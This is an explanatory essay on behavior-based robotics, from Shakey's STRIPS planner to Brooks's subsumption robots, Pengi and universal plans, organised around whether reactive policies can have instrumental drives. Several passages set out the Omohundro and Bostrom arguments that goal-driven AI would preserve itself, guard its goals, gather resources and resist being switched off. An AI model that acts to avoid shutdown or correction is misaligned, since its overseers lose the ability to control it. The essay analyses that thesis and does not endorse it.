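# Behavior-based robotics and the question of whether reactive policies have instrumental drives

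## What it means for a machine to react, to plan and to have an instrumental drive

Behavior-based robotics builds robots from many small control modules, each connecting sensors to motors, whose combined effect produces the robot's behavior. Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was its best-known advocate from the mid-1980s on. His robots moved about offices and laboratories with no map of the building, no plan and no stored goal. Some twenty years later, a different group of writers, worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), began to argue that almost any capable machine with a goal would try to stay switched on and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. This led to the further claim that a machine like Brooks's would have no such tendency of its own, because it never works out which actions would serve a goal. Judging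 that claim requires clear definitions of "react", "plan" and "drive".

### One robot in one corridor

Take a robot that carries mail along an office corridor. The mail room and a charging station are at one end and the offices are at the other. The robot has two driven wheels, a battery gauge and a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. Somebody has left a large box halfway along the corridor.

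A robot's *policy* is the function π that maps its observations so far, o₁ to oₜ, to its next action, aₜ, so that aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ). A programmer may write this function by hand, or a program may learn it from data. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the closely related notion of a strategy, which specifies an action, or a probability for each available action, at every point where the agent has a choice. Both definitions apply however the agent selects its actions, so a thermostat and a chess champion both have policies.

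A *reactive policy* picks the next action from current input and little memory, without predicting and comparing the results of alternatives. Suppose the mail robot has just two rules. When the way ahead is clear, it drives toward the offices. When something is closer than half a meter, it turns toward whichever side has the longer sonar reading. At the box, it turns left until the way is clear, then drives on. Its program doesn't represent the far side of the box or what would have happened if the robot had turned right.

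*Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several candidates. Suppose the same robot has a floor map and a route program. The program computes that the gap to the left of the box is 90 centimeters wide, the gap to the right is 40, and the robot needs 60. It simulates each route on the map and finds that the left one reaches the offices in forty seconds, the right one ends against the box, and turning back never gets there. The robot swings left, and someone watching from a doorway would have seen the same thing both times.

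Reactive robots are allowed a "little memory" because a robot with none is clumsy. Sonar can glance off a smooth wall and return no echo, so the wall disappears from the readings. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that a short memory helps in this case, because a wall that the sonar showed a moment earlier is probably still there. He sorts robot algorithms by whether they store nothing, memories of the past, or predictions of the future. A mail robot that keeps its last few sonar readings for a second or two still counts as reactive here. There is no sharp line between a little memory and a lot, but planning involves making forecasts and comparing them, and reaction does not.

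Goals are a less reliable guide. A visitor who watched the two-rule robot pass the box would probably say it was trying to reach the offices. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), one realization of the 1980s was that an observer can legitimately speak of an agent's beliefs and goals even if the agent uses no symbols for them as it runs. The designer reasoned about the goal beforehand and built only the resulting reactions into the machine.

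### Shakey and the sense-plan-act design

Until about 1985, most researchers assumed that a mobile robot should plan. Gat describes the standard design, sense-plan-act, as three systems in sequence. A sensing system turns raw camera or sonar data into a world model, which is a stored description of the surroundings. A planner uses the model and a goal to generate a plan, and an execution system carries out the steps. Information flows in one direction, from sensing to planning to execution. Carrying out the plan resembles running a computer program, and the hard part is producing the plan.

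The classic case is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on from 1966 to 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch sensors like a cat's whiskers. A large computer elsewhere in the building controlled it by radio. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recall in *Shakey* that the robot's world was half a dozen rooms holding big geometric blocks, which the team had painted so that the camera could pick out their edges.

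*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes Shakey's planning system in detail. The world model was a list of statements in formal logic, such as INROOM(BOX1,R2), meaning that box 1 is in room 2. A goal was a statement of the same kind that was not yet true. For each action the robot could take, the planning program, STRIPS, had a description of what must hold before the action, which statements the action makes false, and which it makes true.

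One worked example in the collection puts the robot Shakey in room 1 and a box in room 2, with a door between them. The task is to get a box into room 1. STRIPS first tries to prove from its model that the goal already holds, and fails. It then looks for an action whose effects would allow the proof, and finds PUSHTHRU, which pushes an object through a door. PUSHTHRU requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so "robot in room 2" becomes a subgoal. A further search finds GOTHRU, which takes the robot through a door and whose conditions already hold. STRIPS then generates a new model in which the robot is in room 2, checks that pushing is possible there, generates another in which the box is in room 1, and proves the goal. The resulting plan has two steps: go through the door, then push the box back through it. When several actions look relevant, the search branches and STRIPS explores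 the consequences of each. The real robot does not move during this process. The second and third models describe worlds that do not yet exist, and Shakey is a planner because it uses them.

Some parts of Shakey worked differently. Two reflexes halted it, one when a whisker touched something and the other when its push bar lost contact with the object it was pushing, although higher-level programs could override both. To pass through a doorway, Shakey used a small table of conditions and actions, which Kuipers and colleagues reproduce. The program scanned the table from the top, carried out the action beside the first true condition, and went back to the top. If the robot was in front of an open door, it went through; if it was near an open door, it lined itself up; if it was near a door in an unknown state, it took a picture. The original reports compare these packaged skills to animal instincts.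 So "reactive" and "planning" describe how a machine makes a particular choice, and the same machine can make choices in both ways.

Brooks judged that Shakey and its contemporaries ran "excruciatingly slowly", in surroundings that their builders had simplified for them, but he attributed most of the computing time to perception and building the world model, not to planning. His deeper complaint was that the planner could ignore the actual world and operate in the model. If someone moves the box in the corridor while the mail robot is computing its route, the plan will be based on the box's old position. Gat adds that if one step has an unexpected outcome, the robot may carry out all the later steps in the wrong place, and describes a researcher having to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop. Shakey had a partial remedy in PLANEX, a program that monitored each plan during execution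 and could replan when something went wrong. Brooks wanted no central model, and his subsumption architecture ran layers of simple reactions in parallel and let higher layers override lower ones.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

Behavior is *instrumental* when it is useful for bringing about something else, as recharging is for a robot that has mail to deliver. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals make the same means useful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain drives, meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave a reason for each drive, using a chess-playing robot as his example. The robot will improve itself, because a faster algorithm would make it play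 better from then on. It will study its own workings first, because a careless change could alter its goals. It will make those goals explicit, so that later versions of itself continue to serve them. It will also remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can use up its resources driving in circles. It will guard its goals against alteration, because a robot with other goals would play less chess, and it will protect itself, because it can't play without power. It will acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with nearly every goal. It will also use those resources efficiently, and Omohundro (2013) makes the reason explicit in *Rational agents have universal drives*: finding an improvement takes effort only once, but the system benefits from it for the rest of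 its life.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) named the thesis and worded it more carefully. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom lists five such things. An agent whose goal lies in the future has reason to preserve itself, since surviving lets it act to bring that goal about. It also has reason to keep its final goals unchanged (goal-content integrity), since it will work for them later only if it still has them. The other three are cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions; technological perfection, because better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values; and resource acquisition, because matter and energy can serve almost any project. Bostrom notes exceptions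 to several of these. Software that can copy itself need not care about any particular body, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The need for cognition can also fall in animals, as in the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain after fixing itself to a rock.

Omohundro and Bostrom both base their arguments on systems that can predict the effects of their actions, though Omohundro's wording can obscure this. He says in his talk that he does not care whether a system consists of neural nets, theorem provers or production systems, and production systems are collections of if-then rules, much like the mail robot's two rules. But he also defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and he makes part of his argument conditional on "some ability to model the future effects of its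 actions". Bostrom includes the condition in his definition of intelligence, which is roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Tarsney, who defends a limited version of the thesis for power in general, similarly assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility. He notes that the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad dispute whether the case for power-seeking succeeds even for such agents, and that the existing theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions.

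### Three routes back to the charger

The word "drive" has also caused confusion. In psychology it means a state of arousal set off by a bodily imbalance, such as hunger, and Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* contrasts this sense with Omohundro's. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although filing taxes serves many human goals. A second ambiguity, about where a self-maintaining behavior comes from, matters more for robots. Suppose that the mail robot turns around in the corridor whenever its battery runs low and goes back to the charging station. That behavior could have arisen in at least three different ways.

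A self-maintaining behavior may be a *built-in drive*, meaning that a designer put it into the machine. For example, an engineer who knows that a flat battery would strand the robot adds a rule that sends it to the charger when the gauge falls below 15 percent. The robot contains only the threshold and the response, so it would keep following the rule even if the charger no longer worked.

The robot's return to its charger may instead be a *trained-in drive*, which is a self-maintaining or power-gaining behavior that training reinforced because it raised reward. In this case, nobody has written a rule about batteries. The robot began with roughly random behavior and received a point for each letter it delivered. On some runs it happened to pass by the charger while its battery was low, and it collected more points afterwards, so the learning program strengthened whatever had led it there.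 This is how model-free reinforcement learning works. It learns from reward which actions are useful in which situations, without being given a predictive model or explicitly building one. After enough runs, the robot goes back to the charger when its gauge reads low. The finished policy need not compute that charging is useful, because that usefulness already shaped the policy during training.

An instrumental drive may also be a *derived drive*, which the agent itself works out, while acting, from a goal and a prediction. For example, a robot might have the goal of delivering as many letters as possible and a model of its own battery. Ten letters are waiting, each needs a separate trip, and the robot has enough charge for one trip. Its program predicts that if it carries on, it will deliver one letter and then run out of power, but if it charges first, it will lose half an hour and deliver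 all ten. It therefore goes to the charger. If only one letter were left and no more were expected, the same calculation would send it straight to the offices.

Omohundro and Bostrom mean derived drives, which follow from a machine's goal rather than being built in. The same reasoning applies whether the threat is a flat battery or a person reaching for the power switch. Omohundro (2016) makes this argument with a remark about chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. An essay in Scientific American about a robot told to fetch coffee argues that the machine's wish to survive is a logical consequence of its having a purpose, and is neither innate nor introduced by humans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) add a condition in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A machine that always takes the action it predicts will lead to the most paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve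 itself, provided it also predicts that its destruction would mean fewer paperclips.

Shakey shows why that proviso matters. It had goals and a planner, STRIPS, that predicted consequences. But the statements Nilsson lists for describing the robot's own state cover things such as its position, heading, touch sensors and camera settings. None concerns its battery charge or whether its power is on. Because STRIPS had no way to represent a shutdown, it could not have derived a reason to avoid one. Shakey did save electricity by keeping its television equipment off except when it needed a picture, but only because its engineers designed it to do so.

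One machine can also combine the three histories. Training may produce a network that plans, and if that network works out for itself that it should recharge, the drive is derived, even though training produced the planner. An onlooker cannot see this history, only a robot with a low battery returning to its charger and perhaps, on another day, backing away from a hand reaching for its switch. If the policy behind that behavior only reacts, which of the three kinds of drive can it have?

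## 1985 to 1991: robots built from layers of reactions

Brooks published the complete wiring of his first robot, Allen, which makes it easier to judge whether a reactive robot can have drives. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) lists eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. A robot at level 0 avoids contact with objects. At level 1 it also wanders, at level 2 it heads for distant places that look reachable, and at level 3 it builds a map and plans routes. The top levels include making plans to change the world and revising them. The list therefore included planning, but when Brooks wrote the paper he had built only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2.

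A robot built on the sense-plan-act design can't move until all its parts are in place. Brooks instead divided the work by behavior. He built a complete control system for level 0, debugged it thoroughly and never changed it again. He then added a second layer to bring the robot to level 1, and added further layers the same way. A new layer can read data inside the layer below and replace some of it. The lower layer keeps running as before and has no part that detects the higher one.

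### Small machines on fixed wires

A layer consists of modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a short list of states and moves to another when a specified event occurs. Every module Brooks had written by 1986 needed fewer than sixteen states. A module also has timers and a few registers, which hold one value each. In each state, the module does one of four things: it waits for an event, such as the arrival of a message or the end of a time delay; computes a value and stores it in a register; tests a condition and goes to one of two states depending on the result; or sends a message.

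The module called Avoid has four states, one of each kind. In the first, it waits for both a force, which sums up the nearby obstacles, and a heading, which is a direction that another module has proposed. The second state, named "plan", only adds the two to get a single direction and stores the result. The third tests whether the resulting movement would be too slight, meaning that it would last less than a second. If so, the module goes back to waiting. Otherwise it enters the fourth state, where it sends a motor command before returning to the first.

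Modules share no memory and communicate only through short messages along wires that the programmer lays down in advance. The receiver never confirms that a message has arrived, and a new message overwrites the last one even if the receiver hasn't read it. Brooks reports that messages got lost "quite often", and writes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that a module might typically send ten messages for every one that the receiver examines. The losses do little harm because the sensors keep producing fresh readings and another message soon follows.

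A higher layer takes control through two kinds of extra wire. An *inhibiting* wire ends at a module's output, and a message on it blocks anything the module sends from that output for a fixed period. A *suppressing* wire ends at a module's input. A message on it blocks the ordinary messages to that input for a fixed period and replaces them, and the receiving module cannot distinguish the replacement from an ordinary message.

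In the 1986 design, the programmer chose the blocking period for each wire, and a single message gave a higher layer control for the whole period. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which the period is always two clock ticks. A tick lasted 0.04 seconds in most of his robots, so a higher layer had to send messages continually to keep control. If the messages stopped, the lower layer regained control of the motors after 0.08 seconds. A robot whose upper layer crashes or runs slowly is therefore less capable but still moves sensibly.

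### Allen's three layers

Allen was about 30 inches high and 17 inches across, and rode on three wheels that steered together. It carried two cameras and a ring of twelve sonars, which it read about once a second. A larger machine elsewhere in the laboratory did most of its computing, and the two communicated by radio.

Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching things. A module called Sonar discards invalid readings and produces a rough map of the obstacles around the robot. From there the data goes two ways. The Collide module checks for anything dead ahead and, if it finds something, sends a halt signal to the module that drives the robot forward. The Feelforce module treats every sonar return as a source of repulsion that weakens with the square of the distance. If dᵢ is the distance to the i-th return and uᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing toward it, the total force is

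F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

If a person stands one meter in front of Allen and a wall is two meters behind it, the person contributes a backward push of 1 and the wall a forward push of ¼, for a net push of ¾ backward. If the person steps up to half a meter, that push rises to 4. Another module, Runaway, monitors the net push and sends a turn-and-drive command whenever it becomes significant. With only this layer running, Allen moved to a large empty space, where the forces roughly cancel, and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives.

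Layer 1 adds Wander, which generates a new random heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid, which combines that heading, as an attractive force, with the repulsion from obstacles. If the heading has strength 1 and points north, a person two meters away to the northeast pushes with strength ¼, and the combined direction is about 12 degrees west of north. At one meter the push is 1, and the direction is 67.5 degrees west of north. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input of the Turn module. Nothing important is lost, because Avoid has already counted the repulsion. The layer doesn't generate alternatives or compare outcomes, though Brooks describes it as planning "ahead a little".

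Layer 2 sends the robot to distant places. When Allen has been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook inhibits the wandering and starts a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks had meant to use the cameras for this search, but the vision module was not ready, and a sonar-based substitute usually picked the most distant point in the room. The result goes to a module called Pathplan as an angle to turn and a distance to travel. Pathplan sends headings to Avoid, and these suppress the random ones. A module called Integrate adds up the robot's movements, measured at the wheels, and Pathplan stops when the total is close enough to the stored angle and distance.

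### When a person steps into its path

Suppose that Allen is crossing the room under all three layers and somebody walks in front of it. The Turn module ignores new commands while Allen is moving, so the robot cannot change heading yet, but the halt line still works. Collide detects an object dead ahead and halts the robot. Once the robot is idle, Turn accepts commands again. By now Feelforce has computed a strong push away from the person. Avoid adds this to the heading from Pathplan, and the robot sets off at an angle.

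Integrate records the detour along with every other movement, so Pathplan receives an updated estimate of the robot's position and sets the next heading from there toward the original destination. Brooks reports that Allen swerved when people walked in front of it but still reached its goal, even when it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. No module represents people or has the task of recovering from an interruption. With only the two lower layers running, the robot would have stopped and swerved in the same way, then continued in whatever direction Wander generated next.

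The same addition can also leave the robot stuck. If a sonar error produced a destination on the far side of a wall, Allen drove toward the wall until the attraction of the goal nearly balanced the repulsion of the obstacle. The remaining force was then too small for Avoid to order a movement, and the robot sat still. A planner with a correct map would have detected that the route was blocked. Allen instead got free when Whenlook detected, after a few seconds, that the robot was idle and started a new search.

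### The stored destination

Brooks's robot Allen had a stored goal in its third layer, although writers often describe his robots as having none. The angle and distance in Pathplan specify a result the robot has not yet achieved, and they remain stored while it swerves, stops and starts again. Brooks calls them a "goal specification" and the layer a "planner". In 1991, he described Allen as "almost entirely reactive", with a "non-reactive higher level layer" that selected a goal to head toward. He thought it more important that both kinds of layer used exactly the same computational parts, so nobody could tell from the network where reaction ended and something else began. That is a good reason to think that goals need no special machinery, but it does not show that Allen lacked a goal.

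Pathplan has a stored goal, but it is not a planner in the sense used for Shakey. Integrate keeps a record of past movement, and Pathplan corrects the difference between that record and the target, much as a ship's autopilot corrects its course. It does not predict the results of alternative moves, such as going left instead of right. This matters for the argument about instrumental drives because a derived drive requires both a goal and a prediction. Shakey had both but could not represent its own power supply. Allen's third layer had a goal but made no predictions, so even a battery reading in one of its registers would have given it no basis for postponing a trip.

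Toto, a later robot by Maja Mataric in the same laboratory, used the same parts to choose routes. As it followed walls and corridors, it assigned a small group of finite state machines to each landmark it found and linked the groups for neighboring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread through the links from that landmark's group, adding up the path length. When the signal reached the group for Toto's current position, it indicated which way to go. Brooks says that this direction follows the shortest path. Toto therefore compared routes before driving, which is a kind of planning, although no part of it held a complete route. Brooks concluded that subsumption systems can make predictions, form plans of a sort and have goals, all without a central model or symbols. His *New Approaches to Robotics*, also from 1991, makes a similar point in its abstract.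 Toto could plan in this way despite being built from the same parts as the earlier robots, so a robot's architecture alone does not establish that its policy is reactive.

### What Brooks said about goals

Brooks's first requirement for a robot in 1986 was that it handle several goals at once, including conflicting ones. His example is a robot inspecting railroad ties. When it hears a train, getting off the tracks becomes much more important than checking the last ten ties, but it must still keep its balance. In a subsumption robot, different layers can work on different goals in parallel, and suppression determines which command reaches the motors. According to Brooks, the advantage is that the robot doesn't have to decide early which goal to pursue.

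Critics had read Brooks's earlier paper, *Intelligence Without Representation*, as a rejection of all internal descriptions of the world. He replied that he accepted partial models suited to a particular task but rejected traditional symbolic representations, along with "explicit representations of goals within the machine". The purpose of most of his robots, which he called Creatures, lay instead in the designer's choice of reactions and in the observer's interpretation of their behavior. This description fits his smaller robots well but Allen's third layer badly.

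One of them, Squirt, weighed about 50 grams and seemed to behave like a nervous insect. It hid in dark corners and came out long after a noise had stopped, to find a new hiding place near where the noise had been. According to Brooks, the lowest layer moved the robot in a spiral whenever its light sensor registered light, and stopped it in the dark. The next layer used two microphones to work out the direction of a sound from the difference in arrival times. If a sharp noise was followed by a few minutes of silence, this layer suppressed the first one and drove the robot in a straight line toward the last noise for a fixed time. Then the first layer took over again. The whole program took up 1,300 bytes and had no representation of danger, hiding or being found.

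Even Brooks used words for moods to describe his robots' behavior. He described Allen as sitting "contented" in its empty space and as "defeated by the obstacle" at the wall. If the person who wired the robot finds such words natural, reports from other observers are weak evidence about what is inside a machine.

### Nothing that read the battery

None of the modules in Allen's three layers reads a battery gauge, and none of the eight levels of competence covers power, so a robot wired this way runs until its batteries are drained. But in his 1986 paper, Brooks wrote that he aimed to build "artificial beings" that could survive for days, weeks or months without human help, and that such robots must be self-sustaining. He also gave saving power as an example of a goal that might conflict with arriving quickly. Five years later, he listed recharging when batteries are low, and not when they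 are full, among the issues that builders of such robots still had to address.

Allen's hours of wandering did not produce the missing behavior, and longer runs would not have done so either. Allen would have explored for longer if it had recharged, so recharging would have been useful to it in the sense that Omohundro and Bostrom have in mind. But usefulness alone changes nothing in a fixed network of wires. Some part of the system, or someone outside it, has to detect that an action is useful and connect it to the motors. Allen had no learning program to do this during training and no forecast to do it in the moment, so the job was left to Brooks, who had not done it. (Other builders did make robots that recharged themselves, some of them decades earlier.)

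Allen's wiring protected it in one way, by making it move away from things that came close. Somebody who walked up to switch it off would probably have seen it retreat and might have taken this for resistance, but it would have retreated from a rolling chair in the same way. The herding experiment shows that this reflex had little to do with staying switched on, because two people could have used it to steer Allen to any spot where its switch was easy to reach. The retreat is a narrow built-in drive that the designer wired in to keep the robot from hitting things.

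This is evidence that a capable reactive robot can lack a drive to keep itself running, but it does not show that every reactive robot must lack one. The subsumption architecture would have allowed Brooks to add a fourth layer that suppressed exploration when the voltage dropped and drove the robot toward a charger.

### The case against plans

By 1987 Brooks had become more hostile to planning than his list of eight levels suggests. The researcher Drew McDermott had asked whether it was worth studying how robots should monitor the execution of their plans, and sorted the possible answers into theism, atheism and agnosticism. Brooks (1987) declared himself an atheist in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do Next*. He wrote that plans are a useful abstraction for someone who designs or observes a system, but "provide nothing to a robot operationally".

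Brooks's argument starts with a robot that has to cross a room. A traditional planner issues a step such as "move from A to B" and leaves the details to another program. When roboticists wrote that program, they often found that it needed its own planner to find a path around the furniture. Some added another to decide how the motors should accelerate. One could also plan the currents in the motor circuits, but nobody he knew of did. At some level everybody stopped planning and wrote a program that "does the right thing". The stopping point was arbitrary, so Brooks saw no reason not to move it up, one level at a time, until no planner was left.

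He gave two examples of engineers who had already moved it. Early robot arms followed a series of exact positions, which required precise models and heavy, expensive machinery. Under the newer method, force control, the arm holds a peg at a tilt and pushes with a chosen force, and the peg slides across the surface until its lowest corner drops into the hole. No program predicts exactly where the peg will be. In the second example, Marc Raibert built a one-legged running machine with separate controls for hopping height, forward speed and body orientation, and no part of it planned where the foot would land.

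The examples are convincing about pegs and legs, but they are much weaker evidence about planning in general, since a method that works for the last few millimeters of an insertion may not work for choosing which of several errands to run first. Brooks also concedes that a "planner" (his quotation marks) must arrange the situation so that the physical constraints are exactly right for the peg to slide home. The person who sets up the task, rather than the robot, has to foresee how the peg will move, so that foresight is available only for situations the person thought about beforehand.

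Brooks supported the argument with a fable about neuroscientists who receive a computer and try to understand it from the outside. They know that running a program involves compiling, linking and loading, so they search the circuits for a separate region for each, and find only noise. They wrongly assume that stages visible to an observer must correspond to parts of the machine. Brooks thought that AI researchers had made the same mistake about people when they saw purposeful behavior and inferred a planner inside. By the same reasoning, outward behavior cannot show that a planner is absent, so only Allen's wiring could show whether it had one.

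### Pengi, a penguin without a plan

At the same laboratory, Philip Agre and David Chapman reached a similar position through software. Their paper *Pengi* (1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo, in which the player moves a penguin around a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Spector explains in *Situated Activity* that both the penguin and the bees can kick the blocks to make them slide. A sliding block can kill a bee. In Pengi, a circuit of logic gates with no memory of its own connects a visual system, which can pick out particular features of the screen, to a simple motor system.

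*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes a situation where no block is in line with the bee. If the penguin kicks one block to the right, that block will slide until it hits a second block, and another kick can then send it into the bee. A conventional planner would produce four steps: go to the left side of the first block, kick it, go to its top side, and kick it again. The program carrying out these steps would have to keep checking that the plan still made sense, since the bee might wander off or another bee might attack.

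Pengi takes the same four actions, but its circuit triggers them in response to patterns. When a block next to the penguin is in line with a bee and nothing is between them, Pengi kicks the block. When such a block is nearby but not adjacent, Pengi moves toward it. When no block is in line with a bee but the two-block arrangement is on the screen, Pengi goes to the first block to kick it at the second. The planner's program makes the final kick because it has reached step four, whereas Pengi makes it because a block is now lined up with a bee. If the bee has moved, the pattern is gone and Pengi does something else, without having to repair a plan.

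The pattern of two blocks is useful only because of what will happen after the first kick, which Agre and Chapman predicted when they designed the circuit. They imagined common sequences of play and then wired in the responses, and they admit that Pengi regularly did silly things in situations they had not wired it for. They also objected when another researcher, James Firby, described them as believing that complex activity needs no anticipation of the future.

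Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, called the idea that Pengi is reactive a misapprehension. One reason he gave is that its visual system stores some information from moment to moment, so identical sensor readings do not always lead to the same action. This is a fair complaint against critics who treated Pengi as a simple lookup table. But a policy with a little memory can still be reactive in the sense used here, and Agre and Chapman say that Pengi "constructs no plans and does no simulation".

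Agre and Chapman also saw more use for plans than Brooks did. They thought a plan was like a set of directions, which a sensible person interprets along the way. They gave three people unfamiliar with the area one sentence of directions for walking from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. All three arrived, although the directions left out a fence, a parking lot and the fact that one of the streets had no sign. Agre and Chapman expected that a harder version of Pengo would sometimes require Pengi to consult such a plan. On this account, a plan can help an agent, provided the agent already knows how to get about without one.

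### Why the approach attracted a following

Brooks and his colleagues had working machines that moved at a lively pace among people. Allen's lowest layer dealt with moving obstacles, while Brooks said earlier projects had tended to end before addressing that problem. He also judged that Allen did better at comparable tasks than the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot that built models of its surroundings, and used much less computation. He made no such comparison with Shakey, which had a different kind of job. Shakey could fetch a box from another room, which Allen could not have done, but it could not have wandered through a busy office.

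The machines also needed very little computing power. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four one-bit infrared sensors. Brooks reports that their three-layer program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. It let them wander, avoid obstacles and chase moving objects, and the collision layer stopped them just short of their target. The six-legged Genghis walked over rough terrain with no central model of its body or even of a single leg. Its builders gave it each new ability by adding to the network without changing what already worked. Herbert collected empty soda cans from people's desks.

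Chapman recalls that in 1985 several researchers, himself included, independently came to think, as Brooks did, that plans were unnecessary for much activity. In 1991, Brooks and Martha Pollack won the Computers and Thought Award, which the organization behind the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gives to outstanding young scientists (IJCAI, 2001). Brooks prepared *Intelligence Without Reason* for the occasion.

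In that paper he denied a rumor that he had been exaggerating to make a point and that he privately expected robots to need a conventional planner on top of their reactions. He wrote that he thought the new approach could be extended "to cover the whole story", including human intelligence. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but doubted that the approach could do without concepts and representations for long. Brooks called it an empirical question, to be answered by building more robots.

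## 1987 to 1998: where pure reaction fell short

Brooks wired Allen's reactions by hand, and Agre and Chapman did the same for Pengi. Marcel Schoppers wanted a program to do the wiring. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) described a planner that takes a goal and produces a *universal plan*, a table or circuit that gives an immediate action for every possible situation. The planner finishes before the robot moves. The robot then repeatedly looks up its current situation and takes the listed action.

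### Planning first, reacting later

Shakey's errand with the box shows how a universal plan differs from an ordinary one. STRIPS produced two steps, going through the door and pushing the box back, that suit only one starting point. A universal plan for the same goal would cover every starting point. If the box is in room 1, the robot does nothing. If the robot and the box are both in room 2, the robot pushes the box through the door. If the robot is in room 1 and the box is in room 2, the robot goes through the door. If somebody carries the box into room 1 while the robot is on its way to fetch it, the first rule applies and the robot stops. If the same person then takes the box back, the robot sets off again, and neither change requires it to repair a plan.

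According to Schoppers, one universal plan compactly represents every classical plan for reaching its goal. His planner builds it from STRIPS-like descriptions of what each action requires and changes, and works out which conditions the robot must monitor at each moment.

A robot that follows such a table makes no forecast when it goes through the door. The table contains that rule because the planner had predicted that a robot in room 2 could push the box. A system can therefore react at run time and still use the results of earlier planning, even though an engineer who inspected the running robot would find only a lookup.

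This makes it harder to classify drives as built in or derived. Suppose the description of pushing had listed a charged battery as a requirement, and another description had covered recharging. The planner would then have added a rule that sends the robot to the charger when the gauge is low. The robot would not derive this drive while acting, so it would count as built in. But a program would have built it in, without any engineer having to decide that the robot should recharge.

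In his dissertation, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers (1989) treats advance planning as a matter of degree. Without any, the program that executes a universal plan can usually find something to do by searching the action descriptions, but its choice may come too late or be seriously wrong. He calls this "muddling along". The planner improves on this by adding rules that let the program skip a search or avoid a pitfall.

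### Ginsberg counts the circuits

Matthew Ginsberg, then at Stanford University, thought the tables would be far too big. In his 1989 paper *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*, he defined a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of actions a robot can execute at once. He then asked whether a robot could hold a complete description of such a function, instead of a method for working out each entry as needed.

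Take a robot with n sensors, each reading yes or no, and a actions, each of which it either takes or doesn't. If the sensors are independent, there are 2ⁿ situations, and in each one the plan can prescribe any of 2ᵃ combinations of actions. The number of different universal plans is therefore

(2^a)^(2^n)

Ginsberg next counted the circuits that might store them. A gate with two inputs has four possible input combinations, so there are 16 types of gate. To describe a circuit of g gates, one must give the type of each gate and say what drives each of its two inputs and each of the a action wires. Every one of those 2g + a connections can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. There are thus at most

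16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size. There must be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have its own circuit, and Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates grows on the order of 2ⁿ.

The calculation is easiest to follow for a single yes-or-no action, such as whether to move. With 20 sensors, the table has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries of one bit each. Describing a gate takes 4 bits for its type and about 15 for each of its two inputs, or 34 in all. Dividing the bits in the table by the bits per gate gives about 31,000 gates. With 40 sensors, the table has more than a trillion entries, a gate takes about 72 bits, and the circuit needs about 15 billion gates, nearly half a million times as many. Forty bits is not much input for a robot, since twelve sonars like Allen's would supply 48 even if each reported only one of sixteen distances.

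Ginsberg pointed out that even in the one-action case, where the circuit only has to decide whether to act at all, the number of gates grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Settling for roughly the right action, such as moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, therefore doesn't avoid this growth.

Ginsberg gave the example of nine lettered blocks that spell "fruitcake" when stacked, which can be arranged in more than 9! (362,880) ways. He also used chess, where a player who sees how to win the queen can assume the rest will be easy, but a universal plan must contain a reply to every move the opponent might make. He doubted that a reasonable number of gates could hold such a plan, because moving one piece by one square can change the right move entirely. However, trained neural networks have since played strong chess without a search program.

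Schoppers imagined a baby wandering about and knocking over the blocks that a robot was stacking, to show why a robot should have its reactions ready. Ginsberg imagined stacking the blocks himself. After the baby had moved his first block twice, he would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. He argued that the choice might depend on many sensor readings, including where the baby was and whose baby it was. Locking the baby in the bathroom is also a clear case of instrumental behavior, because keeping away someone who would undo the work is useful for stacking blocks and for many other jobs. A person thinks of it by predicting what the baby will do next.

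### What the count leaves out

Ginsberg's count is correct, but it concerns arbitrary plans. Nearly all the functions he counted have no pattern, so the right action in one situation gives no clue to the right action in the next. A useful plan may be a rare exception. In his reply in the same magazine, Chapman pointed out that the argument would also prove vision impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure, and Chapman expected everyday activity to have structure too. He added that a little memory can greatly shrink a circuit.

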